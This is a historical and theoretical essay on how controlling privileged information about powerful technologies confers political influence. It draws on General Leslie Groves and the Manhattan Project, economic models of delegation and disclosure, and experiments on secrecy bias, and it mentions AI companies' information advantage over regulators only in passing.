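# Information Control as a Source of Political Power over Transformative Technologies

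## What information control means, and the nuclear background

Information control means withholding information, releasing it selectively, or deciding who may have it. When the information concerns a powerful technology, controlling it can become a source of political power, because a person or agency that knows what others cannot find out may influence policy well beyond their formal authority. Much of the evidence for this comes from the early years of nuclear weapons. The same issue now arises with artificial intelligence, because the companies that build the most capable systems know things about them that governments and the public do not.

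At a Senate hearing in November 1945, Major General Leslie Groves, the Army engineer who had run the wartime US bomb project, estimated that another country working in complete secrecy would need 15 to 20 years to build an atomic bomb. The chairman, Senator Brien McMahon, got him to admit that this was a guess and reminded him that scientists from the project guessed differently. According to the transcript of the Senate Special Committee on Atomic Energy (1945), Groves answered that he had a better basis for guessing than "any other individual", and that the scientists' views depended on how much they had seen of the industrial side. When another senator later asked about raw materials, which Groves had left out of his estimate, he replied, "Not in an open hearing, sir." Most of his critics did not know that the United States had secretly secured nearly all of the world's known uranium,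 as the historian Michael Gordin explains in *How Long Until Armageddon?* They therefore could not examine part of the case for his forecast. The forecast proved wrong when the Soviet Union tested a bomb in August 1949.

### The terms and the claim

The senators had formal authority, the legal or official right to make a decision, because they would help write the law on atomic energy. Real authority is effective control over the decision, whoever has the formal right to make it. Groves had plenty of formal authority in some fields. For example, the government put him in complete charge of atomic intelligence in the summer of 1943, according to the historian Vince Houghton (2013) in *The Principal Uncertainty*. He had no formal authority over foreign policy or postwar legislation, yet Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, count him among the powerful but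 unofficial advisers of late 1945.

Privileged information is information that one party holds and others cannot readily obtain or check. Being able to check information matters as much as being able to obtain it. McMahon, for example, heard Groves's figure but could do little to test it. The holder is the person, agency or company that has the privileged information. The decision-maker is the person or body that has formal authority but depends on the holder for the facts. There is an information asymmetry between them, meaning that one party to a decision knows relevant things that the other does not.

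Many asymmetries do little harm because the decision-maker can turn to an independent source, which is a way to learn the facts without going through the holder. One candidate after the war was Irving Langmuir, a Nobel laureate at General Electric's research laboratory who had visited the Soviet Union. According to Time's *Science* column, he scoffed at Groves's forecast and thought the Russians might manage a bomb in three years. But he could learn only about Soviet scientists from his visit, not about American purchases of ore.

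Accounts of such cases often fail to distinguish three advantages: holding a secret, having expertise, and controlling who may speak to the decision-maker. A secret is a fact that others don't know, such as the extent of the uranium purchases, and it can lose its value as soon as somebody reveals it.

Expertise is the ability to judge what the facts mean, and a person can have it without knowing any secrets. In early 1946 the State Department asked a group of consultants to draft a plan for the international control of atomic energy. The group included J. Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who had directed the Los Alamos weapons laboratory. Zaidi and Dafoe report that the others working on the plan knew little or nothing about how atomic energy worked, so Oppenheimer taught them and then led the drafting. Although he knew secrets, his influence on the group seems to have come from explaining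 things rather than withholding them.

Controlling who may speak to the decision-maker requires no secrets or expertise, so even an appointments secretary can do it. During the war, Vannevar Bush, who headed the government's Office of Scientific Research and Development, carried news of the bomb project to President Franklin Roosevelt and sometimes to Roosevelt's aide Harry Hopkins. In Voices of the Manhattan Project's *General Leslie Groves's Interview*, Groves later recalled that he knew of no other channel to the president.

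Groves had some of each advantage, which makes him a vivid but awkward example. His forecast relied on the uranium secret, but also on his experience of building the plants and on the opinions of industrialists. Houghton (2014) describes in *(W)Archives* how a DuPont official, drawing on the company's work in Moscow, told Groves in May 1945 that Soviet mechanics let machinery "pound itself to death". An opponent could have asked DuPont for the same opinion, so when Groves won an argument, secrecy was not necessarily the reason.

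Zaidi and Dafoe write that secrecy can give "tremendous power to individuals and state institutions" that control the flow of information, and that those who have this power can use it to undermine opponents. Their study examines the Baruch Plan, the 1946 US proposal for international control of atomic energy, to draw lessons for later technologies, including AI. They claim only that secrecy can have this effect, and they tie the power to controlling the flow of information rather than to knowing the most.

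To establish the claim in a particular case, a historian would have to show that the decision-maker would have chosen differently with the holder's facts, and that the difference came from the withholding rather than from the holder's rank, skill or fame. Historians can rarely show both clearly from the record. Zaidi and Dafoe concede that the whole period amounts to a single observation, in which one large shock could have changed the outcome, and they recommend studying the individual episodes within it. They also rely mostly on other historians' work, above all Gregg Herken's *The Winning Weapon*.

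Their own account includes a defeat for Groves, who opposed the State Department's choice of consultants in 1946 and failed to get his own technical advisers appointed instead. The holder of information can also be a leader who keeps it from the public, rather than a subordinate who steers a superior. Zaidi and Dafoe mention Richard Nixon's approach to China, where secrecy allowed a conciliatory move that a hawkish public might have punished.

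### What a bomb requires

An atomic bomb works by fission. A neutron splits a heavy nucleus, which releases energy and more neutrons, and those neutrons split more nuclei. Few materials sustain this chain reaction fast enough to explode. Natural uranium is a mixture of isotopes, forms of an element that differ in atomic weight. Less than 1 percent of it is uranium-235, the isotope a bomb-builder wants. Nearly all the rest is uranium-238, which cannot sustain an explosive chain reaction.

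Engineers can get around this in two ways. The first is to enrich uranium, which means raising the share of uranium-235. The isotopes behave almost identically in chemical reactions, so an enrichment plant has to exploit their slight difference in weight repeatedly. According to Houghton, a Union Carbide executive told US officials in June 1945 that the gas diffusion plant at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, used more than five million delicate barriers to do this. The second way is to run uranium in a reactor, where some of the uranium-238 absorbs neutrons and turns into plutonium. Plutonium is a different element, so chemists can extract it, and it can also fuel a bomb. The Hiroshima bomb used enriched uranium and the Nagasaki bomb used plutonium. Both routes start from uranium ore, so a government might hope to slow its rivals by buying up the ore.

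Most of the money went into making the fissile material. According to figures Groves gave the Senate Special Committee on Atomic Energy, the two main enrichment plants at Oak Ridge had cost about $895 million for research and construction, and the plutonium works at Hanford, Washington, about $350 million including housing. Los Alamos, where the scientists designed the bombs, had cost about $60 million. DuPont alone used more than 10,000 subcontractors at Hanford.

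The basic physics of the atomic bomb was already public. Other countries lacked the industrial plants and a mass of industrial knowledge spread over thousands of firms. Much of the public nevertheless imagined the "atomic secret" as something like a formula that a spy could carry off, and scientists spent a good deal of effort explaining that no such thing existed. Officials and scientists disagreed about where the line between public and secret knowledge ran. McMahon thought that the Smyth Report, the government's own published account of the project, had given away the fundamental science. Groves said that it had not given away all of it, but conceded that the science McMahon called "fundamental" had been known since 1939.

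### Who was in charge, and who could know

The Manhattan Project was the wartime programme, led by the United States with British and Canadian participation, that built the first atomic bombs. The Army Corps of Engineers ran it through the Manhattan Engineer District, a deliberately dull name. Groves, who had overseen the construction of the Pentagon, took command in September 1942. On paper, he had several superiors. Roosevelt had the final say, and under him were Secretary of War Henry Stimson and the Army chief of staff, General George Marshall. A small Military Policy Committee under Bush supervised the work. When Roosevelt died in April 1945, his formal authority passed to Harry Truman.

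Access to the project's secrets depended on two conditions, and US secrecy rules still use both. The first is clearance, which is official permission to receive secret information. Officials grant it after checking a person's background. The second is need to know, which means that even a cleared person receives a particular fact only if their job requires it. Compartmentalization applies need to know to a whole organization by dividing secret work so that each participant knows only what their task requires. Officials have an ordinary security reason for this, since a spy in one compartment can give away only that compartment's secrets.

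Applying the two tests, however, takes judgment. In July 1943 Groves ordered a clearance for Oppenheimer "without delay" against the advice of Army security officials, because he considered Oppenheimer essential, according to an essay in The New York Review of Books. The same discretion can keep people out, even senior ones. Zaidi and Dafoe report that the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, complained officially that they could not get intelligence that Groves held.

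### The Atomic Energy Act of 1946

When the war ended, no statute governed atomic energy. The military backed the May-Johnson bill of October 1945, which opponents feared would leave the armed services in control. McMahon introduced a rival bill in December. Groves told McMahon's committee that he favoured a special commission with "complete authority over all activities in the field", subject only to Congress and the president. He added that people who had gained knowledge and experience on the project should continue to serve. News of Soviet atomic spies in February 1946 strengthened the supporters of military control, but an amended version of McMahon's bill became the Atomic Energy Act, which Truman signed on 1 August 1946.

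The Act created the Atomic Energy Commission, with five civilian members whom the president appointed and the Senate confirmed. At the start of 1947 the commission took over the Army's plants, laboratories and bombs. The government became the owner of all fissionable material, and anyone transferring uranium ore after mining it needed a licence. A Military Liaison Committee represented the armed services. Congress also set up a Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, with members from both houses, and required the commission to keep it fully and currently informed. On paper, at least, this gave some legislators a right to the facts that they had not had during the war.

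The Act also created a legal category called Restricted Data. It covered all data on the manufacture or use of atomic weapons, the production of fissionable material, and the use of such material to generate power, except data the commission decided it could safely publish. Under ordinary secrecy rules, information is open until an official classifies it, but Restricted Data was secret from the moment it existed, whoever produced it, until the commission released it. As the Act is usually read, a physicist who worked out a bomb design at home, without seeing a government file, would have produced Restricted Data.

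People who needed access had to pass an investigation of their character, associations and loyalty, and disclosing information with intent to injure the United States could be punished by death. Congress took formal authority over the bomb programme away from the Army but did not reduce the amount of privileged information, which was now defined by statute and under civilian control.

### Two plans for international control

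Congress also barred the exchange of information with other nations on industrial uses of atomic energy until it was satisfied that effective international safeguards existed. The State Department was meanwhile trying to design such safeguards. In January 1946 Secretary of State James Byrnes formed a committee under his deputy Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal, a former chairman of the Tennessee Valley Authority, the federal power agency. In March its consultants, led by Oppenheimer, produced what became the Acheson-Lilienthal Report.

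The consultants believed that inspection alone would not work, so they proposed that a United Nations body, the Atomic Development Authority, should own and mine all the raw material for fission and have a monopoly on every activity that could lead to a bomb. Countries would keep peaceful research and power plants, which the authority would supply with "denatured" fuel containing an added isotope meant to make it useless for explosives. The consultants admitted that a capable state could reverse the denaturing, and it later proved less effective than they had hoped. They wanted the authority's plants spread among countries so that no single state would end up with all of them if the scheme collapsed. The United States would hand over its material and facilities in phases and would not stop its own atomic work before the authority existed. The report did not settle what would happen to the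 existing bombs.

Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present a US proposal to the new United Nations Atomic Energy Commission, which was separate from the domestic commission. Baruch kept the outline but changed much of the substance. His June 1946 plan left mining and refining to private industry. The international authority would manage only the dangerous activities and inspect or license the rest. The plan also promised swift punishment for violators and removed the great powers' Security Council veto on atomic matters.

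Baruch also insisted on a survey of Soviet resources as a first step. The Soviet Union would have had to reveal secret information before the United States gave up anything comparable, and the United States could then have withdrawn without losing much. Zaidi and Dafoe call this a "hidden U.S. veto".

The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, answered within days with a plan that reversed the order. It required the destruction of all atomic bombs within three months of the treaty taking effect, and it kept the veto. Historians doubt that Moscow expected Washington to accept. When Baruch's plan came to a vote in December 1946, ten countries supported it, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which in practice was enough to defeat it.

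## Why the better-informed party gains influence

The law did not require the senators on McMahon's committee to accept Groves's forecast, but people with formal authority often defer to those who know more. Sociologists and economists have studied why for about a century. The German sociologist Max Weber gave the classic account in *Economy and Society*, published shortly after his death in 1920. He wrote that a political master facing trained officials is like a dilettante facing experts. An outsider could acquire or hire the officials' technical expertise, but can rarely learn what is in their files without their help.

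Weber thought officials use secrecy to protect what they know. He called the official secret the "specific invention of bureaucracy" and believed that officials defended it far beyond the fields where it had some justification. He argued that they resist parliament's attempts to learn the facts through its own experts or inquiries because a poorly informed parliament is weak. He added that even the Russian tsar could seldom get anything lasting done against the wishes of his bureaucracy.

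In *Bureaucracy and Representative Government* (1971), William Niskanen, an American economist who had worked in the Defense Department, tried to work out how much such an advantage is worth. He described a bureau that is the only supplier of a service. Everyone can see what the legislature wants, but only the bureau's officials know what the service costs. They want the largest budget they can get and make the legislature a single take-it-or-leave-it offer.

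Suppose that a legislature values the first unit of a service at $10 million, the second at $9 million, the third at $8 million and so on, and that each unit costs $6.5 million to produce. A legislature that knew this cost would buy four units, since the fifth is worth only $6 million. The bureau instead offers eight units for $52 million. The legislature values eight units at exactly $52 million, so it has no reason to refuse, and the bureau ends up twice as large as it should be. The $8 million net benefit from the first four units is used up by the $8 million loss on the other four.

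Critics objected that the legislature in Niskanen's model is oddly passive. Gary Miller and Terry Moe (1983), in *Bureaucrats, Legislators, and the Size of Government*, pointed out that legislators set the terms of the bargaining. They can conceal how much they value the service and ask the bureau to price several amounts of it, so that officials cannot tailor an offer to the most the legislature will pay. Legislators can also audit the bureau, or compare its costs with those of a contractor or another agency. In the example, one audit that found the $6.5 million figure would end the bureau's advantage. These remedies are convincing for road-building or postal services, but weaker when few people are allowed to see the accounts and only one organization does the work, as with the wartime bomb project. Even in that case, Niskanen's model has limited application, because it covers budgets and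 costs, and most of what Groves had to say to senators was about other matters.

### When a superior approves what she cannot judge

In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, Aghion and Tirole (1997) took up Weber's idea and asked when a superior who can always overrule a subordinate will choose not to. In their model, a decision-maker has formal authority, and a subordinate, here the holder, investigates possible projects for her. The projects initially look alike to both of them, and some are so bad that she would rather do nothing than pick one blindly. Both then try to find out what the projects would bring, and each learns either everything or nothing.

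If the decision-maker learns the facts, she chooses the option she prefers. If only the information holder learns them, he proposes the option he prefers and she approves it. Suppose that she learns the facts with probability 0.2 and he does with probability 0.9. She then decides on her own knowledge in 20 percent of cases. His choice prevails in (1 − 0.2) × 0.9 = 72 percent, which gives him real authority in those cases even though he has no formal authority. In the remaining 8 percent, neither learns the facts and nothing happens.

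She approves because his interests partly overlap with hers. Suppose his favourite project brings her, on average, half of what her own favourite would. She can then expect 0.2 + (0.72 × 0.5) = 56 percent of the best possible result if she follows him when she is ignorant, but only 20 percent if she ignores him. Deferring to him is therefore sensible, even though she knows he is pursuing his own interests.

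However, the 72 percent figure overstates what the holder gains. In the simplest version of the model, a half overlap means that the two prefer the same project half the time, and in those cases she would have made the same choice with full knowledge. He gets a project she would not have chosen in 36 percent of cases, and only those would count as influence by the test a historian has to apply to Groves.

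Aghion and Tirole list conditions that shift real authority to subordinates while superiors keep the formal right to decide. A superior with too many matters to supervise has less time to learn about each. Urgency also shifts authority downwards, as does requiring several superiors to agree before they intervene. Groves's position had most of these features before anyone classified a document, because the wartime president was overloaded and short of time, and Groves answered to several people at once.

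In the model, the decision-maker also has a reason to leave the holder some discretion. He works hard to find good projects because he expects to get his way, so if she checks more, he investigates less. This differs from ordinary policing, where everyone knows in advance what counts as misconduct and more checking improves behaviour. If a government wants its experts to look for unfamiliar options, supervising them closely will reduce the effort they put into the search.

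A further result is that a subordinate has less reason to share information with the decision-maker the more likely he is to learn the facts himself. Suppose he has early information that would make her own investigation easier. Sharing it raises the chance that she learns the facts and makes the decision herself. He gains from that only if the share of his benefit that he would keep under her choice is larger than his own chance of learning the facts. A subordinate who is 90 percent likely to learn them will therefore share only if her preferred option would give him more than 90 percent of the benefit he would get from his own.

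If the informed party had the formal right to decide, he would no longer fear that the other party could use his information to overrule him. In the basic model, an informed party with formal authority shares at least as much as a subordinate does, though Aghion and Tirole note that this result can reverse when sharing is itself costly and the two parties have similar aims.

A superior who knows less than her subordinate can sometimes make him reveal part of what he knows by refusing to approve any proposal until he proves it is not harmful. This works only if he can offer proof that she can verify and she can tolerate doing nothing. Secrecy tends to rule out such proof, and a president in the middle of a war may not be able to tolerate inaction.

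### What a biased adviser can credibly say

Advisers often cannot prove what they say. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) studies an adviser who can say anything without penalty to a decision-maker who cannot check it. Economists call this cheap talk. Suppose the right size of a programme lies between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely, and only the adviser knows it. The decision-maker wants the programme to be exactly that size, while the adviser always wants it 0.1 larger. Each person's loss is the square of the difference between the size the decision-maker chooses and the size that person wants.

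Honest reporting cannot last here. If she believed every number he gave, he would add 0.1 to the truth. She would expect this and subtract 0.1, so he would add more, and she would soon learn nothing from his precise numbers.

Vaguer statements can still be credible. Suppose he says only "below 0.3" or "above 0.3". If he says "below", her best choice is 0.15, the middle of that range, and if he says "above", it is 0.65. When the right size is exactly 0.3, he would like 0.4, which is 0.25 away from both of her choices, so he has no preference between the two statements. When the right size is lower, he prefers to say "below", and when it is higher, he prefers to say "above", so he tells the truth in both cases. With a bias of 0.1, no finer set of statements would always keep him truthful.

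The two ranges are unequal because the listener expects an information holder who favours a larger programme to ask for more. The listener therefore learns more from a statement that a small programme is enough than from a statement that a large one is needed.

The average losses under different arrangements are as follows.

| Arrangement | Decision-maker's loss | Holder's loss |
|---|---|---|
| She decides without advice | 0.083 | 0.093 |
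| He says "below 0.3" or "above 0.3" | 0.031 | 0.041 |
| He makes the choice himself | 0.010 | 0 |
| He reports honestly and she believes him (unstable) | 0 | 0.010 |

The holder also suffers from her distrust. He would do better under complete honesty than under vague advice, but he cannot credibly promise to be honest.

She does better still by handing him the choice. He then sets the programme 0.1 too large every time, so her loss is 0.1 squared, or 0.010, about a third of what she loses by keeping the decision and listening to vague advice. Wouter Dessein (2002) showed in *Authority and Communication in Organizations* that delegation generally beats advice of this kind when the holder's bias is small compared with the decision-maker's uncertainty. In this example, she should delegate if the bias is below about 0.29 and decide alone if it is higher.

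However, delegation has to be binding. His choice reveals the right size, since she can work it out by subtracting 0.1. If she could still overrule him, she would be tempted to make that correction. He would anticipate this, and they would be back to vague advice. A decision-maker who hands over a choice but keeps a veto she is ready to use may get little of the benefit.

Cheap talk lets the holder influence each of her decisions, but it does not move them in his direction on average. She chooses 0.15 in 30 percent of cases and 0.65 in the other 70 percent, which averages 0.5, the same as the average right size. Crawford and Sobel assume that she knows his bias and reasons correctly about it, so she may be badly informed but is not systematically wrong. If Groves persistently moved policy towards his own views by controlling information, he needed more than the ability to make claims that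 nobody could check.

### How influence can survive suspicion

Checking the facts can take more effort than it is worth. In Aghion and Tirole's model, suppose a decision-maker follows an informed party who has a 90 percent chance of knowing the facts and whose interests overlap with hers by half. She can expect 45 percent of the best result, so learning the facts herself is worth at most the other 55 percent. If their interests overlap by nine-tenths, she can expect 81 percent, and learning the facts is worth at most 19 percent. As long as checking would take more effort than it is worth to her, the informed party can pull decisions his way year after year without deceiving anybody. A regulator faces the same calculation when its staff know less about AI systems than the companies that build them.

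Secrecy makes it harder for a decision-maker to check the information holder's claims, because the decision-maker must find experts who have clearance or get clearance for those who do not. Ordinary security rules have this effect even when the holder does not intend it, so it is hard to tell from the record whether a holder was hiding something from a superior or following the rules.

A holder can also choose which facts to disclose. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* contrasts cheap talk with situations in which a holder can withhold information but cannot lie about it, for instance because he would have to produce documents. In those situations, withholding bad news can reveal it, through a process economists call unraveling. Suppose an agency has tested a weapon and graded it from 1 to 5. An agency with a 5 publishes the grade. Silence then suggests a 4 or lower, so an agency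 with a 4 would rather publish than let people assume something worse. The same reasoning applies to a 3 and then to a 2, until only an agency with a 1 has nothing to gain from publishing. Everyone therefore takes silence to mean a 1.

Paul Milgrom and John Roberts (1986), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, examined what it requires. The decision-maker must reason this suspiciously and know what sort of facts the holder has and which way he wants to push her. If she lacks that knowledge, rival advisers can make up for it, but generally only when their interests are sufficiently opposed. Even then, rivals can expose only what they know, and most of Groves's critics did not know about the uranium.

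Unraveling stops before everything is disclosed when outsiders are unsure whether the holder has any facts to disclose, a point Ronald Dye made in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (1985). Suppose results fall on a scale from 0 to 1, and higher results help the holder. If the decision-maker thinks there is a 50 percent chance that he has a result, he can hide anything below about 0.41, and she will treat his silence as worth 0.41. If she is 90 percent sure that he has one, he can hide only results below 0.24. She still makes no error on average, because she allows for the chance that he is hiding a low result. But a holder whose result is 0.1 does much better than he would if she knew it. He therefore gains more by concealing that the information exists than by concealing only its contents.

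Legal secrecy also blocks the inference from silence to weakness, because it provides an innocent reason for saying nothing. When Groves declined to discuss raw materials, the senators could not tell whether the missing facts helped or hurt his case. The facts helped it, so senators who took his silence as a sign of weakness would have been wrong about his evidence, though closer to the truth about the Soviet bomb.

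People are not always as suspicious of silence as the theory assumes. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Ginger Jin, Michael Luca and Daniel Martin, 2021) reports a laboratory experiment in which some participants saw a number and decided whether to reveal it to others, who then guessed it. Those who saw low numbers often kept quiet, and the guessers, who should have assumed the worst, guessed too high. With listeners like these, a holder of information gains on average from staying silent, which cannot happen in models with perfectly rational listeners.

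In other settings, people are quick to suspect anyone who withholds information. *Hiding personal information reveals the worst* (John, Barasz and Norton, 2016) describes withholding as conspicuous and "therefore suspect" in a culture where sharing is normal. Its seven experiments concern personal information that people chose to withhold, so the finding may not apply to weapons programmes, which nobody expects generals to discuss openly.

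People who hold a secret can even gain from letting others know they have one. *This article explains the secrecy paradox, but don't tell anyone!* argues that secret knowledge brings status and a sense of power only when others are aware of it, so its holders must hint at what they know without revealing it. Officials can do this through anonymous leaks. *Unnamed but Reassuring (2024)* covers two survey experiments with nationally representative samples and argues that such leaks can raise public support for military force, because people infer that the policy is succeeding. The public draws this conclusion without the evidence needed to check it.

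The holder's influence also depends on the structure of the problem. In the cheap-talk example, a decision-maker who learned a single number would know the result of every possible choice. Many policy problems have no such number. Suppose that four plans are worth 100, 60, 30 and 10 to the decision-maker, but she does not know which is which. The holder prefers the plan worth 60 and proves its value to her. The other three are worth about 47 on average, so she accepts his plan rather than gamble on one of them. She loses the chance of 100, even though everything he told her was true and she could verify it.

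Steven Callander, Nicolas Lambert and Niko Matouschek (2021) develop this idea in *The Power of Referential Advice*, which studies experts who, like many doctors, describe some of the alternatives as well as the option they recommend. In their model, the extra information can strengthen the expert rather than weaken him, because he picks which alternatives to describe and can use them to discourage the decision-maker from exploring further. In the example, he might also prove that one of the other plans is worth only 10. The remaining two would then be worth 65 on average and she might try one of them, so he would do better to keep that to himself. If he instead revealed the plan worth 100, she would reject his recommendation at once. A holder's gain from describing alternatives depends on which ones he picks and on what the decision-maker can infer from them about the rest.

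This form of influence is hard to detect afterwards because it involves no lies, and the decision-maker may remember a well-documented choice. To find evidence of it, an investigator has to look for the options that the decision-maker never saw.

### Do people trust secrets too much?

Everything so far, apart from the laboratory guessers, assumes that people judge information on its merits. Travers, Van Boven and Judd (2014), in *The Secrecy Heuristic*, tested whether Americans give information more credit simply because it is secret. The three psychologists suspected that people use secrecy as a heuristic, or rule of thumb, for judging quality.

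*How secrecy can distort data (2013)*, a press account of the research, describes a first experiment with 97 people recruited online. Each played a State Department adviser recommending whether the United States should support four foreign politicians. They read one favourable and one unfavourable fact about each. Some were told that the unfavourable facts had been classified and the favourable ones were public, and others were told the reverse. On a scale from 1 to 5, average support was 2.53 when the unfavourable facts were secret and 3.01 when the favourable facts were.

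In the second experiment, 56 students read two real government papers from 1995 about whether to stop Belarus from selling fighter jets to Peru. The State Department paper favoured intervention and the National Security Council paper opposed it, according to the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank. The researchers told each student that one paper had been secret. Students rated the quality of the supposedly secret paper 7.46 out of 11 on average and the public one 6.93, according to *Do Intel Analysts Believe Info Is Good Just Because It's Secret?* (Richey, 2013). The p-value is the probability of a gap at least this large if the label made no difference. Richey gives it as 0.24 but calls the result significant at the 0.05 level, so the intended figure was probably 0.024.

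The effect may also have differed between the papers. According to the press account, the National Security Council paper scored 8 when students thought it had been secret and 6.89 when they thought it had been public. If both sets of figures are right and the two groups were of equal size, the label barely changed the State Department paper's score. Students may have been more impressed by secrecy when the paper carried the National Security Council's name.

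Participants in the third experiment read a 1978 National Security Council memo about jets for Taiwan, according to the researchers' newspaper article, which Schneier quotes in *Secret Information Is More Trusted*. The researchers again found that secrecy raised people's opinion of the document. People also thought better of others' decisions when those decisions were based on secret information, a finding quoted in The Dish's *Our Secret Bias* (2013). An official might therefore gain approval for a policy by mentioning that it was based on secret intelligence.

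One reader of Richey's article, who signed as Dick Heuer, objected that preferring secret reports may not be an error. Such reports might really be more accurate than newspapers, and anyone who calls the preference a bias should show that they are not. The objection has some force against the first experiment, where participants had only a claim they could not test, so its origin was a reasonable clue. It is weaker against the second, because the students had the whole text and a stamp could not change the quality of its argument.

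Online volunteers and students do not run foreign policy, so later studies of professionals matter more. *Algorithm Perception When Using Threat Intelligence in Vulnerability Risk Assessment* reviews some of these, including a study by Pedersen and Jansen in which a mixed group of professionals and students of intelligence gave secret information more weight than open information. The effect disappeared when the problems became simpler. In *Meta-informational cue inconsistency and judgment of information accuracy*, Mandel, Irwin and colleagues (2023) showed professional analysts ratings of a source and its information, but not the information itself, and found no effect of secrecy.

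The results suggest a modest tendency rather than a general law. The tendency appears when a problem is hard and a reader has to weigh actual material, as officials do when they consult secret reports. A paper from the National Intelligence University (2023), which trains US intelligence staff, argues that US intelligence agencies strongly prefer classified to open sources, and that this sometimes makes their work less accurate. That preference could come from habit or from the pride of people who collect secrets for a living, and the experiments do not show which.

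Daniel Ellsberg thought the damage was worse in people who see secrets every day. He had worked on Vietnam policy at the Pentagon and at the RAND Corporation, a research organization with close ties to the military, and in 1971 he leaked the Pentagon Papers, the Defense Department's secret history of the war. In his memoir *Secrets* (2002), he recalls warning Henry Kissinger in late 1968, shortly before Kissinger became Nixon's national security adviser. Kissinger had long handled top secret papers as a consultant, but Ellsberg told him he was about to receive perhaps fifteen or twenty higher clearances, some of which he had not known existed.

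Ellsberg told Kissinger that he would first feel exhilarated, and then foolish for having written about these subjects for years without the facts. Within weeks he would forget that feeling and start to think everyone else was foolish. It would take him two or three years to notice that the secret material was often wrong or incomplete. Until then, he would listen to people without the clearances while wondering what they would say if they knew what he knew. He would also have to mislead them about how much he knew, and would concentrate on that instead of listening. Ellsberg warned that he would become "incapable of learning from most people in the world", however much experience they had.

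Ellsberg published this account from memory more than thirty years later, after he had become a famous opponent of government secrecy. If he was right, giving a decision-maker full access to the secrets could solve one problem and create another, because she would stop listening to outsiders who might correct the secret information. He recalls that when he met Kissinger again in 1970 and urged him to read the Pentagon Papers, Kissinger asked whether there was really anything to learn from them.

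## Groves, compartmentalization and what Truman was told

Ellsberg was warning a man who was about to see more secrets than almost anyone around him. Groves had a similar position in the wartime bomb project, and he knew far more about the work than either of the presidents he served. The job the Army gave him in September 1942 was mainly construction.

### From building plants to choosing targets

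Groves was then a colonel who oversaw the Army's building programme and hoped for a combat posting overseas. He was awarding $600 million a month in contracts, according to *Who Was the Man Behind the Manhattan Project?* (Isenstein, 1995). His first task on the bomb was similar, building the plants that would make the fissile material. According to Zaidi and Dafoe, he then took on scientific research, weapon design, security and intelligence, and eventually helped plan the bombing missions and make policy.

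Groves started with supplies. The War Production Board rationed scarce materials, and he asked its head, Donald Nelson, to give the project the highest priority rating, AAA. When Nelson did not agree at once, Groves said he would have to tell the president, and Nelson gave way. In the Nuclear Museum's *Robert S. Norris' Interview* (2013), Groves's biographer Robert Norris points out that nobody had told Nelson what the project was. So Nelson could not judge whether it deserved the rating. He also had no easy way to find out how little contact Groves had with the White House. Groves later said he saw Roosevelt only once.

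Groves chose Oppenheimer to direct research and weapon design at Los Alamos, although others doubted that he could run anything, and then supervised the laboratory himself. Groves said in his interview for Voices of the Manhattan Project that his subordinate Kenneth Nichols ran Oak Ridge, while Los Alamos was "completely under me" apart from the paperwork.

The Army's intelligence staff was initially responsible for security and assigned the job to Major John Lansdale, a lawyer in civilian life. Lansdale asked each regional command to pick an officer who would report directly to him, bypassing the local commander. According to a history of US counterintelligence on the Federation of American Scientists website, Lansdale's group worked out of the intelligence staff's office but answered to Groves on all important matters. Groves later brought a security section into his own office because,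 he said, someone capable had to be in Washington to deal with the FBI. He also put Lansdale in charge of overseas intelligence. From 1944, Groves chaired the Anglo-American trust that bought uranium ore, which gave him the facts behind his forecast to the Senate.

Groves also kept the planning of the attacks on Japan in his office. He gave "the targets and everything to do with that" to General Thomas Farrell, who had become his second-in-command early in 1945.

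Secrecy helped make each of these additions look sensible, because giving a new task to another office would have meant telling more people about the bomb. Groves also had a real claim to most of the jobs. A planner choosing targets, for example, needed to know when the bombs would be ready and how powerful they would be, and Groves had that information.

Groves also had much influence over when a president would face the question of using the bomb. In early 1945 he pressed DuPont to run the Hanford reactors at higher power, remove the fuel sooner and shorten its cooling time. Norris cites a calculation that the plutonium for the first test and the first plutonium bomb would otherwise not have been ready until October or November.

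### Who could see the whole project

At its peak, the project employed about 160,000 people in 39 states and Canada, by Isenstein's count. Most of them knew little about it, and Norris gives the example of the trucks that carried plutonium from Hanford to Los Alamos. Drivers in a convoy from Hanford took the plutonium as far as Utah without knowing where it was going, then handed it to a convoy from New Mexico whose drivers did not know where it had come from.

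A compartmentalized organization needs at least one place where someone puts the pieces together. For the Manhattan Project, that place was a small suite on the fifth floor of the War Department's building in Washington, where Groves worked with a handful of staff. Isenstein, reporting on research by the historian Stanley Goldberg, writes that only Groves and his secretary knew the full scope of the project. That is probably too strong for the last months of the war, because Norris says Farrell also knew everything by then. Still, compartmentalization hid much less from Groves, who designed it, than from anyone working within it.

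Groves's superiors were entitled to any information they wanted. The Military Policy Committee was supposed to supervise him, and Groves wrote up its minutes. At first the minutes listed the committee's decisions. Then he added an item called "General Groves reported the following decisions". This item grew until the last few sets of minutes contained almost no decisions by the committee, even though its formal authority had not changed.

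Groves recalled making only about four written reports to the top of the government. He delivered the first in December 1942 and wrote the second in August 1943. In the eight or nine months between them, he sent nothing and nobody asked for anything. He wrote the August report in a hurry because he had heard that Roosevelt was about to meet Churchill in Quebec and feared that the United States "might get stung badly" if the president went without one. The report arrived too late, and Marshall told an aide to put it in the safe.

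During that gap, the engineers could not make a working barrier for the gas diffusion plant. Groves said he saw no reason to go to Marshall when all he could tell him was that things were going badly. In the disclosure models, a superior who hears nothing suspects bad news, but by Groves's account Marshall assumed that Groves was doing his best. Groves thought this was a mistake and said that in Marshall's place he would have demanded reports, although he admitted that the arrangement was "very convenient from my standpoint".

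Marshall did not ask partly because he disliked interfering with subordinates. Groves also believed Marshall thought the Allies should be ready to fight the war without the bomb. And Marshall was busy running the war, like the overloaded superior in Aghion and Tirole's model. Groves could not remember any dealings with Stimson before the autumn of 1944, but by April 1945 they were meeting constantly.

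Groves gave these recollections about twenty years later, and he may have exaggerated how little anyone supervised him because he wanted credit for the project's success. Alex Wellerstein warns that another of Groves's interviews from the 1960s is "self-justifying to a fault", in the annotated documents that accompany *The Most Awful Responsibility*, his 2025 book on Truman and the bomb. Bush also kept Roosevelt informed in conversation, so Roosevelt knew more than the count of four reports suggests.

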